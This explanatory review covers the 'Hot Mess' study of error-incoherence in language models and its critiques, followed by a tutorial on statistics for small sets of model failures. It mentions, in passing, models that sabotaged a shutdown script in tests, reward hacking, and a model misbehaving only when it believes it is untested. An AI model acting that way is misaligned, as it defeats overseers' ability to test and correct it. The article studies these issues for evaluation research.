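In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments on three leading models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of model size, they used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and checked the results on the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

The tests included GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), 5,700 questions from MMLU, and the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In other tests, models answered questions about topics such as being shut down. The researchers also trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

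On the knowledge tests, each model answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 runs were enough for a stable estimate over a whole test, but not necessarily for a single question. A model that fails a question 1% of the time has a 74% chance of not failing it in any of 30 runs.

### What happened as models grew

Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, which they took as a sign of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but rose on the hardest, because variance there fell more slowly than bias. The researchers call the rise on the hardest questions "noisy". Results on GPQA were similar. Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU, where its error-incoherence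 did not rise with size even on the hardest questions.

The result was clearer for the small imitation models, whose bias fell much faster than their variance as they grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the models learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the results on model size mixed at best. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five MMLU groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. The post also argues that the imitation experiment has little to do with misalignment, because the smallest models' large bias came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a different goal.

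### Why an occasional slip can get the highest score

In the most detailed statistical criticism, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues re-analysed the size results and found that the measure can give a nearly reliable model the worst possible score.

The open-weight models answered with a single letter, so each run gives a probability of 1 to one option and 0 to the others. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replaced the zeros with a tiny number, 10⁻¹². A wrong answer then has an error of L = −ln(10⁻¹²) ≈ 27.6, and a right answer has an error of practically zero. If g is the share of runs that give the correct answer, the average error is

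error ≈ (1 − g)L

An option that the model picks in a share p of its runs has an average log probability of about −(1 − p)L. Because L is so large, modest differences in p become enormous in the geometric mean. An option picked in eight runs out of nine gets about two billion times the weight of an option picked in one. The average answer is therefore almost entirely the model's most common answer, even if the model often gives others. If m is the share of runs with that most common answer, then

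squared bias ≈ (m − g)L

variance ≈ (1 − m)L

L cancels when we divide, so the error-incoherence of a single item is about

(1 − m) / (1 − g)

Suppose the model is right in eight runs out of nine. Its most common answer is the correct one, so m and g are both 8/9 and the ratio is 1. The ratio would still be 1 if the model were wrong only once in a million runs. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right one in the ninth, m is still 8/9 but g is 1/9, so the ratio is 0.125.

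Graham and colleagues scored several made-up sets of nine answers with the original study's own code:

| Nine answers to a three-option question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Right eight times, wrong once | 1.000 |
| Same wrong option eight times, right once | 0.125 |
| Right four times, one wrong option three times, the other twice | 0.997 |
| Each option three times | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores higher on incoherence than one that spreads its answers evenly over the three options.

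Replacing the logarithms with squared differences hardly helps. The first two rows would then score 0.889 and 0.111. On a single coding check, error-incoherence equals the pass rate y, since y(1 − y) divided by 1 − y is y. So on any one item, the score gets closer to 1 as failures become rarer.

A score of 1 is reasonable if we want to know whether all of the model's errors are departures from its usual answer, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model behaves erratically.

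### How the measure can rise while answers become steadier

The same problem affects whole tests. With answers given as letters, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose that two models take a test of 40 items:

- The weak model always gives the same wrong answer on 20 items and is right eight times out of nine on the other 20.
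- The strong model is right eight times out of nine on 10 items and always right on the other 30.

In nine runs of the test, the weak model gives 200 wrong answers, of which 180 are the steady mistakes and 20 are slips. Its error-incoherence is 20/200, or 0.10. The strong model gives only 10 wrong answers, all of them slips, so its error-incoherence is 10/10, or 1. The strong model's score is ten times as high, although it gives half as many inconsistent answers.

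Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the original data. For the made-up models, these would give:

| Measure | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Flip rate: answers that differ from the model's most common one | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-disagreement: pairs of runs on an item that give different answers | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Lapse rate: wrong answers on items that the model usually gets right | 11.1% | 2.8% |
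| Entropy, which grows as answers spread over more options | 0.17 | 0.09 |

In the real data, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This was true even on the 20% of MMLU questions that each family's largest model reasoned about longest. Graham and colleagues found the same on GPQA.

These measures also depend on accuracy, but in the opposite direction. A model that is always right scores zero on all four, so they should eventually fall as models approach perfection. They measure the amount of inconsistency, whereas error-incoherence measures the share of errors that is inconsistent. That share can rise without the amount rising, just as double negatives can cause a growing share of failures without causing more of them. Graham and colleagues show that better accuracy alone could produce the rise on hard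 questions, but they do not rule out other causes.

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-analysis, which covers only the effect of size in the three open-weight families. In the main results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the models stated a probability for each option instead of choosing a letter, so the approximate formulas don't apply. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns when these models answered with letters.

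The same uncertainty can nevertheless count as bias in one of the two formats and as variance in the other. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 90% on every run, its answers never vary, so its remaining error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead picks the correct letter on 90% of runs, its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

### What wrong answer keys would do

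Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that every answer key was correct. If a key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer seems to make the same mistake every time, which the measure counts as bias.

Suppose a model errs at random on 1% of runs, on a test of 2,000 items. If the answer key is correct, the model's error-incoherence is 1. If 2% of the key is wrong, each pass through the test produces about 20 real errors and about 40 correct answers marked wrong, the same ones each time, and error-incoherence drops to about 0.34. With the same faulty key, a model that errs on 0.1% of runs would have an error-incoherence of about 0.05.

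Better accuracy can therefore raise or lower the measure. As a model improves, the measure approaches 1 if the remaining errors are slips, and 0 if they are mostly mistakes in the answer key. Answer-key mistakes might help explain why error-incoherence fell with size on the easy MMLU questions, where the larger models made few real errors. This is only a hypothesis, but it is worth testing because one re-annotation flagged about 6% of the MMLU questions it checked.

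### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence increased with the length of a model's reasoning across the models and tests, and they consider this their most robust finding. To measure length, they sorted questions by how much text a model wrote, on average, before answering, or by how many actions it took on a programming task.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions. Imran, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on complex tasks but that there is no reason to expect them to pursue wrong goals more often. This argument assumes that ordinary mistakes vary between runs. A model with a misconception can make the same mistake every time, and harder questions could have exposed more misconceptions. On the science questions, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length,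 but variance grew faster.

The arithmetic behind Graham and colleagues' criticism doesn't easily explain this result either. Higher accuracy tends to raise error-incoherence, but accuracy generally fell as reasoning got longer, so this effect would more likely have hidden the trend than created it. Wrong answer keys are a more plausible explanation for the result on the knowledge tests. They would account for a large share of the errors on easy questions, making those errors look consistent, but only a small share on hard ones.

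A second analysis avoids both problems by comparing runs on the same question. Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

Even this doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model less consistent. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. A model may also reason for longer on the runs where it is undecided, in which case the length would result from the inconsistency rather than cause it.

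In the closest thing to an experiment, the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that more reasoning does not simply cause more incoherence. They suggest that a larger budget gives models more chances to find and correct errors, but they couldn't check this because companies do not publish how the budgets work.

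Combining answers had a stronger effect. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of different sizes. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging can help with questions, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file, with other attempts.

### The share of error and its amount

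Another objection is that error-incoherence does not measure how much error there is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model's error-incoherence would be above 99.9%, but the post argues that this is no reason to conclude it would not pursue harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

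One of the researchers replied in the comments and accepted part of the criticism. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study had not measured two other kinds of coherence, according to the reply: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run are related. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

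The team then revised its blog post about the study. It now uses the term "error incoherence" and explains that this concerns what errors look like "rather than how frequently they occur". The team had originally written that larger models do not reliably become less incoherent "on hard problems", but now summarises the effect of intelligence as an "inconsistent relationship". It still presents the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals the models were not trained to pursue.

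The researchers kept their main argument. They point out that developers already work hard to reduce their models' total error, but hardly anyone works on its composition. As long as powerful models remain imperfect, it matters how they fail. The actions of many copies of a model can add up if they all go wrong in the same direction, whereas if each goes wrong differently, the next run is less likely to continue a harmful project that an earlier one began. On this view, a model that secretly pursues its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

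This argument is reasonable for failures that occur often on the same item, but it is much weaker for rare ones, because error-incoherence can be close to 1 whether a rare failure is a random slip or a purposeful act. Suppose a model takes the same harmful action in one run out of 1,000 and behaves well in the others. Even with squared differences, its error-incoherence on that item is 0.999, as if the action were almost pure noise. Yet the model might have taken many steps toward a single end within that one run. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it might contribute no errors to the measurement.

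Hägele and colleagues expect bias, the consistent part of the error, to dominate in more capable models if developers reward the wrong thing in training, because these models will learn to pursue it more reliably. They believe their own tests were largely free of this problem, so they recommend more research on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted.

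### Do models repeat the same wrong answer?

When a model's most common answer is correct, the logarithmic version of error-incoherence is close to 1 whether its wrong answers are all different or all the same. Other studies have directly measured whether models repeat the same wrong answers.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) calculated the share of wrong answers that went to the most common wrong one on questions that models had failed. The wrong answers were more concentrated than if they had been spread evenly over the options, and on many questions they were all the same. The concentration was higher in models built for reasoning. One tempting option could produce this pattern without any deeper tendency in the model, and the share is automatically 100% if only one answer is wrong.

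Chance agreement is much less likely in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which asked models to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order. Six models each saw 300 images three times. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave identical wrong sequences 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. So many sequences are possible that most of this agreement must come from a steady tendency to misread particular images.

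Whether agents' errors are consistent or random depends on the difficulty of the task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted how many different sequences of actions four models used when they repeated the same task. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with one or two sequences and 41–65% on tasks with four or more. On the hardest tasks, however, consistency was no longer associated with higher accuracy for three of the four models. Of 61 cases in which a model acted consistently on a hard task, the grader marked 52 as wrong, and the study classifies about 70% of these 52 as genuine consistent errors.

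A model's answers can vary even when it isn't confused. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may be ambiguous, or that a model may have no preference between the options and still have to pick one. They mention tests in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. The sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

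To reduce these problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either had a clear answer or involved high stakes, and asked each one 20 times. A language model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models further trained on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves far more often. Graham and colleagues do not claim that this proves ordinary models are coherent, because they chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse.

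### Rerunning a small set of failures

An analyst with 20 failures from a single run of 2,000 items can estimate error-incoherence by rerunning those 20 items, but has to be careful with the formula. In an earlier example, ten of the 2,000 items fail every time, another 1,000 each fail on 1% of runs, and the rest never fail. About half of the test's failures are slips, so the true error-incoherence for pass-or-fail outcomes is about 0.5.

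The 20 failures will typically include the ten items that always fail and ten of the others. If the analyst reruns each of the 20 items 30 times, the first ten will produce 300 failures and the other ten only about three. Applying the formula to these 600 reruns gives an error-incoherence of about 0.01, because they leave out the other 990 items that could have failed.

The correct estimate of the probability that a failure disappears on a rerun is the average pass rate of the 20 items in the new runs, excluding the original run. Ten items never pass and ten pass about 99% of the time, so the estimate is about 0.5. This works because each item entered the sample through one failure.

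More reruns make each item's pass rate more precise, but the share of slips is still estimated from only 20 items. If ten are steady failures and ten are slips, the exact 95% interval for that share is 27% to 73%. The analyst should also record which wrong answer each run gives. Alongside the share, the report should give the rates of steady failures and slips over the whole test, which here are about 0.5% each.

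## Searching a small set of failures for patterns

Once an analyst knows that the 20 failures are real, they will naturally look for what the failures have in common. Suppose the 2,000 items come from 40 equally large categories, such as dates, units and percentages, and three of the failures are about dates. If failures fell into the categories at random, we would expect an average of half a failure in each, and the binomial formula gives only about a 1.3% chance that three or more would be about dates.

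Three failures about dates are weaker evidence of a weakness with dates than they appear, because the analyst would have been just as interested in three failures about units or percentages. Even if the model has no weak spot, the chance that at least one of the 40 categories gets three or more failures is slightly over 40%.

This is the problem of *multiple comparisons*: the more tests an analyst makes on the same data, the more likely it is that some look significant by chance. If m independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

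1 − 0.95^m

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For 40 tests the chance is 87%. The example with dates gives a lower figure because failures come in whole numbers. Two failures in a category have a p-value of 0.09 and three have 0.013, so a category needs at least three to reach the 5% level, and each category has a 1.3% chance of a false alarm.

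### Comparisons that nobody counts

Analysts usually define a category only after reading the failures and noticing a pattern, such as three that mention dates. They could equally have noticed three long questions, or three whose answer was zero, so nobody can say how many comparisons they made.

Other choices increase the number of analyses. An analyst might have three reasonable definitions of failure, depending on whether refusals and faulty reasoning count, along with two models, two prompts and five cut-offs for a "long" question. That makes 60 analyses. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 95%. The analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

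Running only one of the 60 is still unsafe if different data would have led to a different analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*. They discuss a study of extrasensory perception in which students seemed to predict where erotic pictures would appear, but not other pictures. Its author replied to critics that he had not arrived at the hypothesis by exploring the data. Gelman and Loken answer that many other results would also have fitted the theory, such as success with all the pictures, or success only in the second half of the session, which would have looked like learning.

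They do not accuse researchers of cheating, and they think it reasonable to refine a hypothesis after seeing the data, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers four responses: a stricter significance threshold, preregistration, sensitivity analyses (repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices), and abandoning the approach to testing that creates the problem. A sensitivity analysis is easy here, since the analyst can run all 60 versions and publish the results. But it can't validate a category the analyst invented after reading the failures, because the same three failures about dates would support the pattern in most of the 60 versions.

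### Using the same failures twice

*Circular analysis* means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Suppose an analyst describes every item by 50 yes-or-no properties, each true of half the items and none related to failure. If the properties are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one splits the 20 failures 15 to 5 or more unevenly. An analyst who picks that property and tests it on the same 20 failures will get a p-value below 0.05. On 20 new failures, the expected split would be 10 to 10.

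Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the distortion can be. They selected points in brain scans whose responses varied between conditions, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell from those points which task a person was doing. The classifier appeared to be right more than 90% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the points using separate data, accuracy at recognising the task fell to 50% for both random numbers and real scans.

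Kriegeskorte and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on different halves of the data, but they had chosen the points using both halves. An analyst makes the same mistake by finding a pattern in all 20 failures, then splitting them in two and using the second ten to confirm it.

Collecting only failures can also be circular. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A program that searches for errors could return only the other 10%, and a reader might conclude that the model always fails on such images.

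### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

If the analyst fixes the list of patterns in advance, standard corrections can account for its length. Suppose there are eight patterns and the aim is a 5% error rate. The table gives the eight p-values in order, with the limit that each method compares them to:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
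| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.460 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, six patterns would count as significant.

The *Bonferroni* method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m, and applies that limit to every p-value. Only one pattern passes.

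*Holm's* method compares the smallest p-value to 0.05/m, the next to 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Two patterns pass. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, and it never finds fewer patterns, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most 0.05 × r/m, and accepts every pattern up to that rank. Here r is 5, so five patterns pass. The fourth pattern's p-value is above its own limit, but the pattern passes because the fifth p-value is below its limit. This method controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false patterns among those it accepts. A developer choosing what to investigate next can usually tolerate a few false leads, but someone announcing a specific weakness should probably use Holm.

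The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, if they have a certain kind of positive dependence. Tests of mutually exclusive categories meet neither condition, since a failure about dates can't also be a failure about units. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For eight tests this is about 2.7, and none of the patterns would pass.

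Apparent patterns in a small set of failures can disappear when tested. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested 34 properties of questions from a benchmark of long texts. For 20 of them, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate differed by at least ten percentage points between questions with and without the property. Only one of the 20 had a p-value below 0.05, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction raised that p-value from 0.008 to 0.28. For that property, the difference in error rates was 36 points in the data that suggested it and 5 points in held-out data.

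### A permutation test for the largest cluster

The three corrections work on a list of separate p-values. For a question such as "is this cluster of failures larger than chance would produce?", a *permutation test* is more direct:

1. Count the failures in the largest cluster.
2. Shuffle the 20 "failure" labels over the 2,000 items, leaving the categories unchanged.
3. Count the largest cluster in the shuffled data, whichever category it is in.
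4. Repeat this B times, perhaps 10,000. If c shuffles give a cluster at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

With 40 equal categories, the largest cluster has three or more failures in about 42% of shuffles, four or more in 4.9%, and five or more in 0.4%. Three failures about dates are therefore unremarkable, four are barely significant, and five are good evidence of a pattern.

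The analyst searches all the categories again after every shuffle, so the test accounts for the search. It also handles categories of different sizes, as long as the analyst compares something like p-values instead of raw counts, which would favour large categories. Categories can overlap too. Repantis and colleagues kept each question's properties together and shuffled only the errors, so properties that usually occur together still did in every shuffle.

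The test assumes that any item could equally well have received any label. If items come in families of similar problems, the analyst should shuffle whole families. The choice of what to shuffle also determines what a significant result means. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 hard tasks by which of 18 models failed on them, then shuffled each model's results separately 1,000 times. The real groups were much clearer than the shuffled ones, which shows that the models' failures are related. But this could happen just because some tasks are harder than others for every model.

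### Why few failures make every test weak

No correction can make up for a lack of failures. Suppose a property is true of half the items and the model fails only four times. Even if all four failures have the property, the two-sided p-value is 0.125, so no result could be significant. An analyst who tests ten such properties with the Bonferroni method needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, which takes at least nine failures, all with the property or all without it.

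With 20 failures, a single test needs a split of 15 to 5 to reach significance. If the analyst tests 40 such properties and applies Bonferroni, the split must be 18 to 2, which means a failure rate nine times as high on one side. Patterns in small categories are no easier to detect. If the model fails five times as often on dates as on each other category, the dates category has only about a 17% chance of getting the four failures it needs in the permutation test. If it fails ten times as often, the chance is a little over half.

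A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that there is no pattern. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of 115 to 160 questions in which one property raised the error rate by ten percentage points, from 40% to 50%. Their procedure, which requires a pattern to hold up in a second set of data, found this one in 1.5% to 3.7% of simulations. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to find it about 80% of the time. Their real audits had 58 to 66 errors each, about three times as many as the made-up test.

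An interval, such as the earlier one for questions with a negation, is more informative than the words "not significant" because it shows how large an effect would still be consistent with the data.

### Regression with few failures

Properties often overlap. Questions with a negation may also be longer, for example, and an analyst might want to know which property matters. The usual tool is *logistic regression*, which models the failure probability p as

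ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_kx_k

Each x is a property of the item. When failures are rare, e^b is roughly the factor by which the property multiplies the failure rate, with the other properties held constant.

The number of failures limits how many properties the model can include. A popular rule is to have at least ten *events per variable*, where an event is the rarer outcome, here a failure. With twenty failures, the model could include at most two properties.

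van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, found little support for this number. Of three well-known simulation studies, one supported the rule, another found that severe problems mainly occur at two to four events per variable, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. Part of the disagreement came from how each study treated data sets in which the regression broke down. In new simulations, van Smeden and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on the total sample size and the strength of the effects. With six to ten events per variable, the coefficients were on average 8% too far from zero, and 31% in the worst scenario. In these simulations the rarer outcome made up at least 10% of the data, so they say little about failure rates of 1%.

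Richard Riley and colleagues have since published formulas that replace the rule for clinical prediction models. The formulas calculate the required sample size from the overall event rate, the number of predictors and how well the model should predict. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children*, a 2026 study, still cites the old rule of ten events per variable as the conventional minimum.

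The regression has no finite estimate for at least one coefficient under *separation*, when a property or combination of properties perfectly predicts whether some or all items fail. *Bring More Data!* describes the simplest case, in which one cell is zero in a two-by-two table of property against outcome. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 items contain a table and none of the 20 failures do. The best-fitting coefficient for tables is then minus infinity, as if a table made failure impossible. Software stops at some large negative number, which can differ from one program to another.

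Separation is very common when failures are few. If 5% of items have a property unrelated to failure, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 failures has it. With five such properties, the chance of separation on at least one is 89%. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* points out that an enormous standard error is a practical warning sign of separation.

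*Firth's penalty* keeps the coefficients finite. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood, ln L(b). Firth's version maximises

ln L(b) + ½ ln |I(b)|

where |I(b)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. At extreme coefficients this determinant approaches zero, so its logarithm pulls the solution back. The penalty corresponds to the Jeffreys prior. For a single yes-or-no property, it amounts to adding half an item to each cell of the two-by-two table. In the example, the estimated odds of failure on items with a table become 0.46 times those on other items, instead of zero.

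In the simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, Firth's penalty reduced the average bias from 8% to 0.4% at six to ten events per variable. But it can't supply missing information, so if no items with a table failed, the interval for the table coefficient remains very wide. The penalty also makes the predicted number of failures too high, by about half a failure for each coefficient in the model. With ten properties and an intercept, the model would predict about 25 failures where there were 20. Adjusting the intercept afterwards is a known fix.

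With 20 failures, including one or two properties chosen in advance is usually better than putting ten in the regression model and keeping those that look significant. Dropping the others after seeing the results is another forking path, and Firth's penalty doesn't correct for it.

### Automatic tools

Several programs search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly, a task known as *slice discovery*. Some try combinations of recorded properties, while others cluster the inputs by similarity and leave a person to work out what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

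*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such clusters. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of images from two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and at random selections of errors, without knowing which was which. For each group, they described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected images matching each description. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

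Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a tool's group were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions of all the tools' groups (61%). Three people who saw the same group all gave the same description only a quarter of the time.

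Plumb and colleagues instead trained models to have known weaknesses. On artificial images of simple shapes, four tools found 43% to 88% of the weaknesses, and only 2% to 9% of the groups of images they returned were false. On real photographs, the tools found 9% to 48%, even by a looser standard. The researchers couldn't calculate the share of false groups for the photographs, because the models could have had unplanted weaknesses too. Most of the tools did worse on rarer kinds of image. The weaknesses planted with artificial images were also easy to find, since the models failed on nearly every image in a planted group.

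There is less evidence on language models, but Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, measured what happens when failures are scarce. They had GPT-5.4-mini write short programs that recognise a model's typical mistakes, such as calling a function that doesn't exist. Across five models and four tasks, the programs caught between 45% and 99% of the model's invalid outputs in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was Gemma3-12B writing TypeScript. It was right 95% of the time, which left only 25 failures to learn from, and the programs caught 4% of the invalid outputs.

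The number of clusters that a tool finds does not by itself show how varied a model's failures are. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a tool that generates questions and clusters the failures, reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. It concludes that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways. But a clustering program will often find more clusters when it is given more failures, so the correlation could arise even if the models all failed in the same ways.

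Some tools do control false discoveries. Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with a set amount of allowed error, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery. The number of groups to test therefore doesn't have to be set in advance. However, Slice Finder tests only groups that already show a large difference in the same data, which may weaken its control of false discoveries.

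*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to a fixed list of groups. Its proof assumes that no group is extremely rare and that the model's error varies appreciably within each group. A model that almost never fails nearly violates the second assumption.

Repantis and colleagues propose JANUS, a procedure that compares real properties with shuffled copies and then uses separate data to check the properties that pass. It has no formal guarantee. When they shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of audits in one setting, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same check. Using ten times as many shuffled copies reduced the JANUS rate to about 4%.

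### Testing the pattern on fresh items

The cleanest solution is to use the 20 failures only to form a hypothesis, and to test it on items that weren't used to form it. The analyst can then read every transcript, run any tool and even use failures from a deliberate search, because none of this biases the later test.

Splitting the original test in half would leave about ten failures for each purpose, so it is usually better to make new items, as Vendrow and colleagues did for their questions about which of two events came second.

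Before running the new test, the analyst should write down:

- a definition of the category precise enough for someone else to sort items by it
- what counts as a failure, and who or what will judge it
- the model version, prompt and settings
- the number of items and the comparison that will decide the question.

In the example with dates, the model failed on 3 of 50 items about dates (6%) and 17 of the other 1,950 (0.9%). If those were the true rates, about 190 new items of each kind would give 80% power to detect the difference. But the analyst picked out dates because they had unusually many failures, so the true failure rate for dates is probably below 6%. If it is 3%, the same power requires about 650 of each.

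A confirmed pattern may not have the cause the analyst assumes. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns in a test they had designed themselves, and five of the six involved the same difficulty, following a chain of several lookups. If questions about dates are also longer, the analyst can separate the two effects by writing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they involve a date. The analyst also needs to check the answer keys for date questions and other questions equally carefully, because a mistake in the program that generates the date questions would look just like a weakness in the model.

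If exploration suggests three hypotheses, the analyst can test all three on fresh items and apply Holm's method to only those three p-values, however many patterns came up earlier. Adding items until a result becomes significant would raise the false-alarm rate again, unless the analyst uses a test designed to allow it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops such a test for the claim that a model's accuracy reaches a set level in every group above a minimum size. The auditor can keep searching for groups that fall short and stop at any time without exceeding the stated error rate. The test can show that at least one group falls short without identifying the worst one.

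## What audits of machine learning papers have found

Several audits have examined statistical practice in machine learning papers, but none appears to have looked specifically at analyses of rare failures. The closest evidence on how often published papers make the mistakes described so far comes from these general audits and a few re-analyses of individual studies.

### Missing statistics in benchmark papers

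In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. One expert per paper then answered questions about what the benchmark measured, how its items were chosen and how the paper compared models.

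Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 17.1% chose any of their items at random. Random selection matters just as much for failure rates, because a confidence interval assumes that the items are a random sample from a stated population.

A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement between the two experts, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 across all the questions. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean they agreed 76% of the time, as they would if each were independently wrong about 14% of the time. At that error rate, a true share of 3% would show up as 16%. The question about statistics was probably easier than most, so its error rate is likely lower, but the 16% is still less precise than it looks.

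The audit left out benchmarks that AI companies publish without going through a conference. It also recorded whether a paper used statistics without checking that they were appropriate, so a paper with a Wald interval based on two failures would have counted among the 16%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also states that 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, but this figure appears to come from the same audit.

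### Mistakes in formulas and calculations

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. They drew the papers at random, in equal numbers from each year. GPT-5 searched each paper for mistakes, and a second pass removed apparent false alarms.

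The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Over half of the mistakes were mathematical, and most were minor. It flagged a mistake that might affect the results or their interpretation in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

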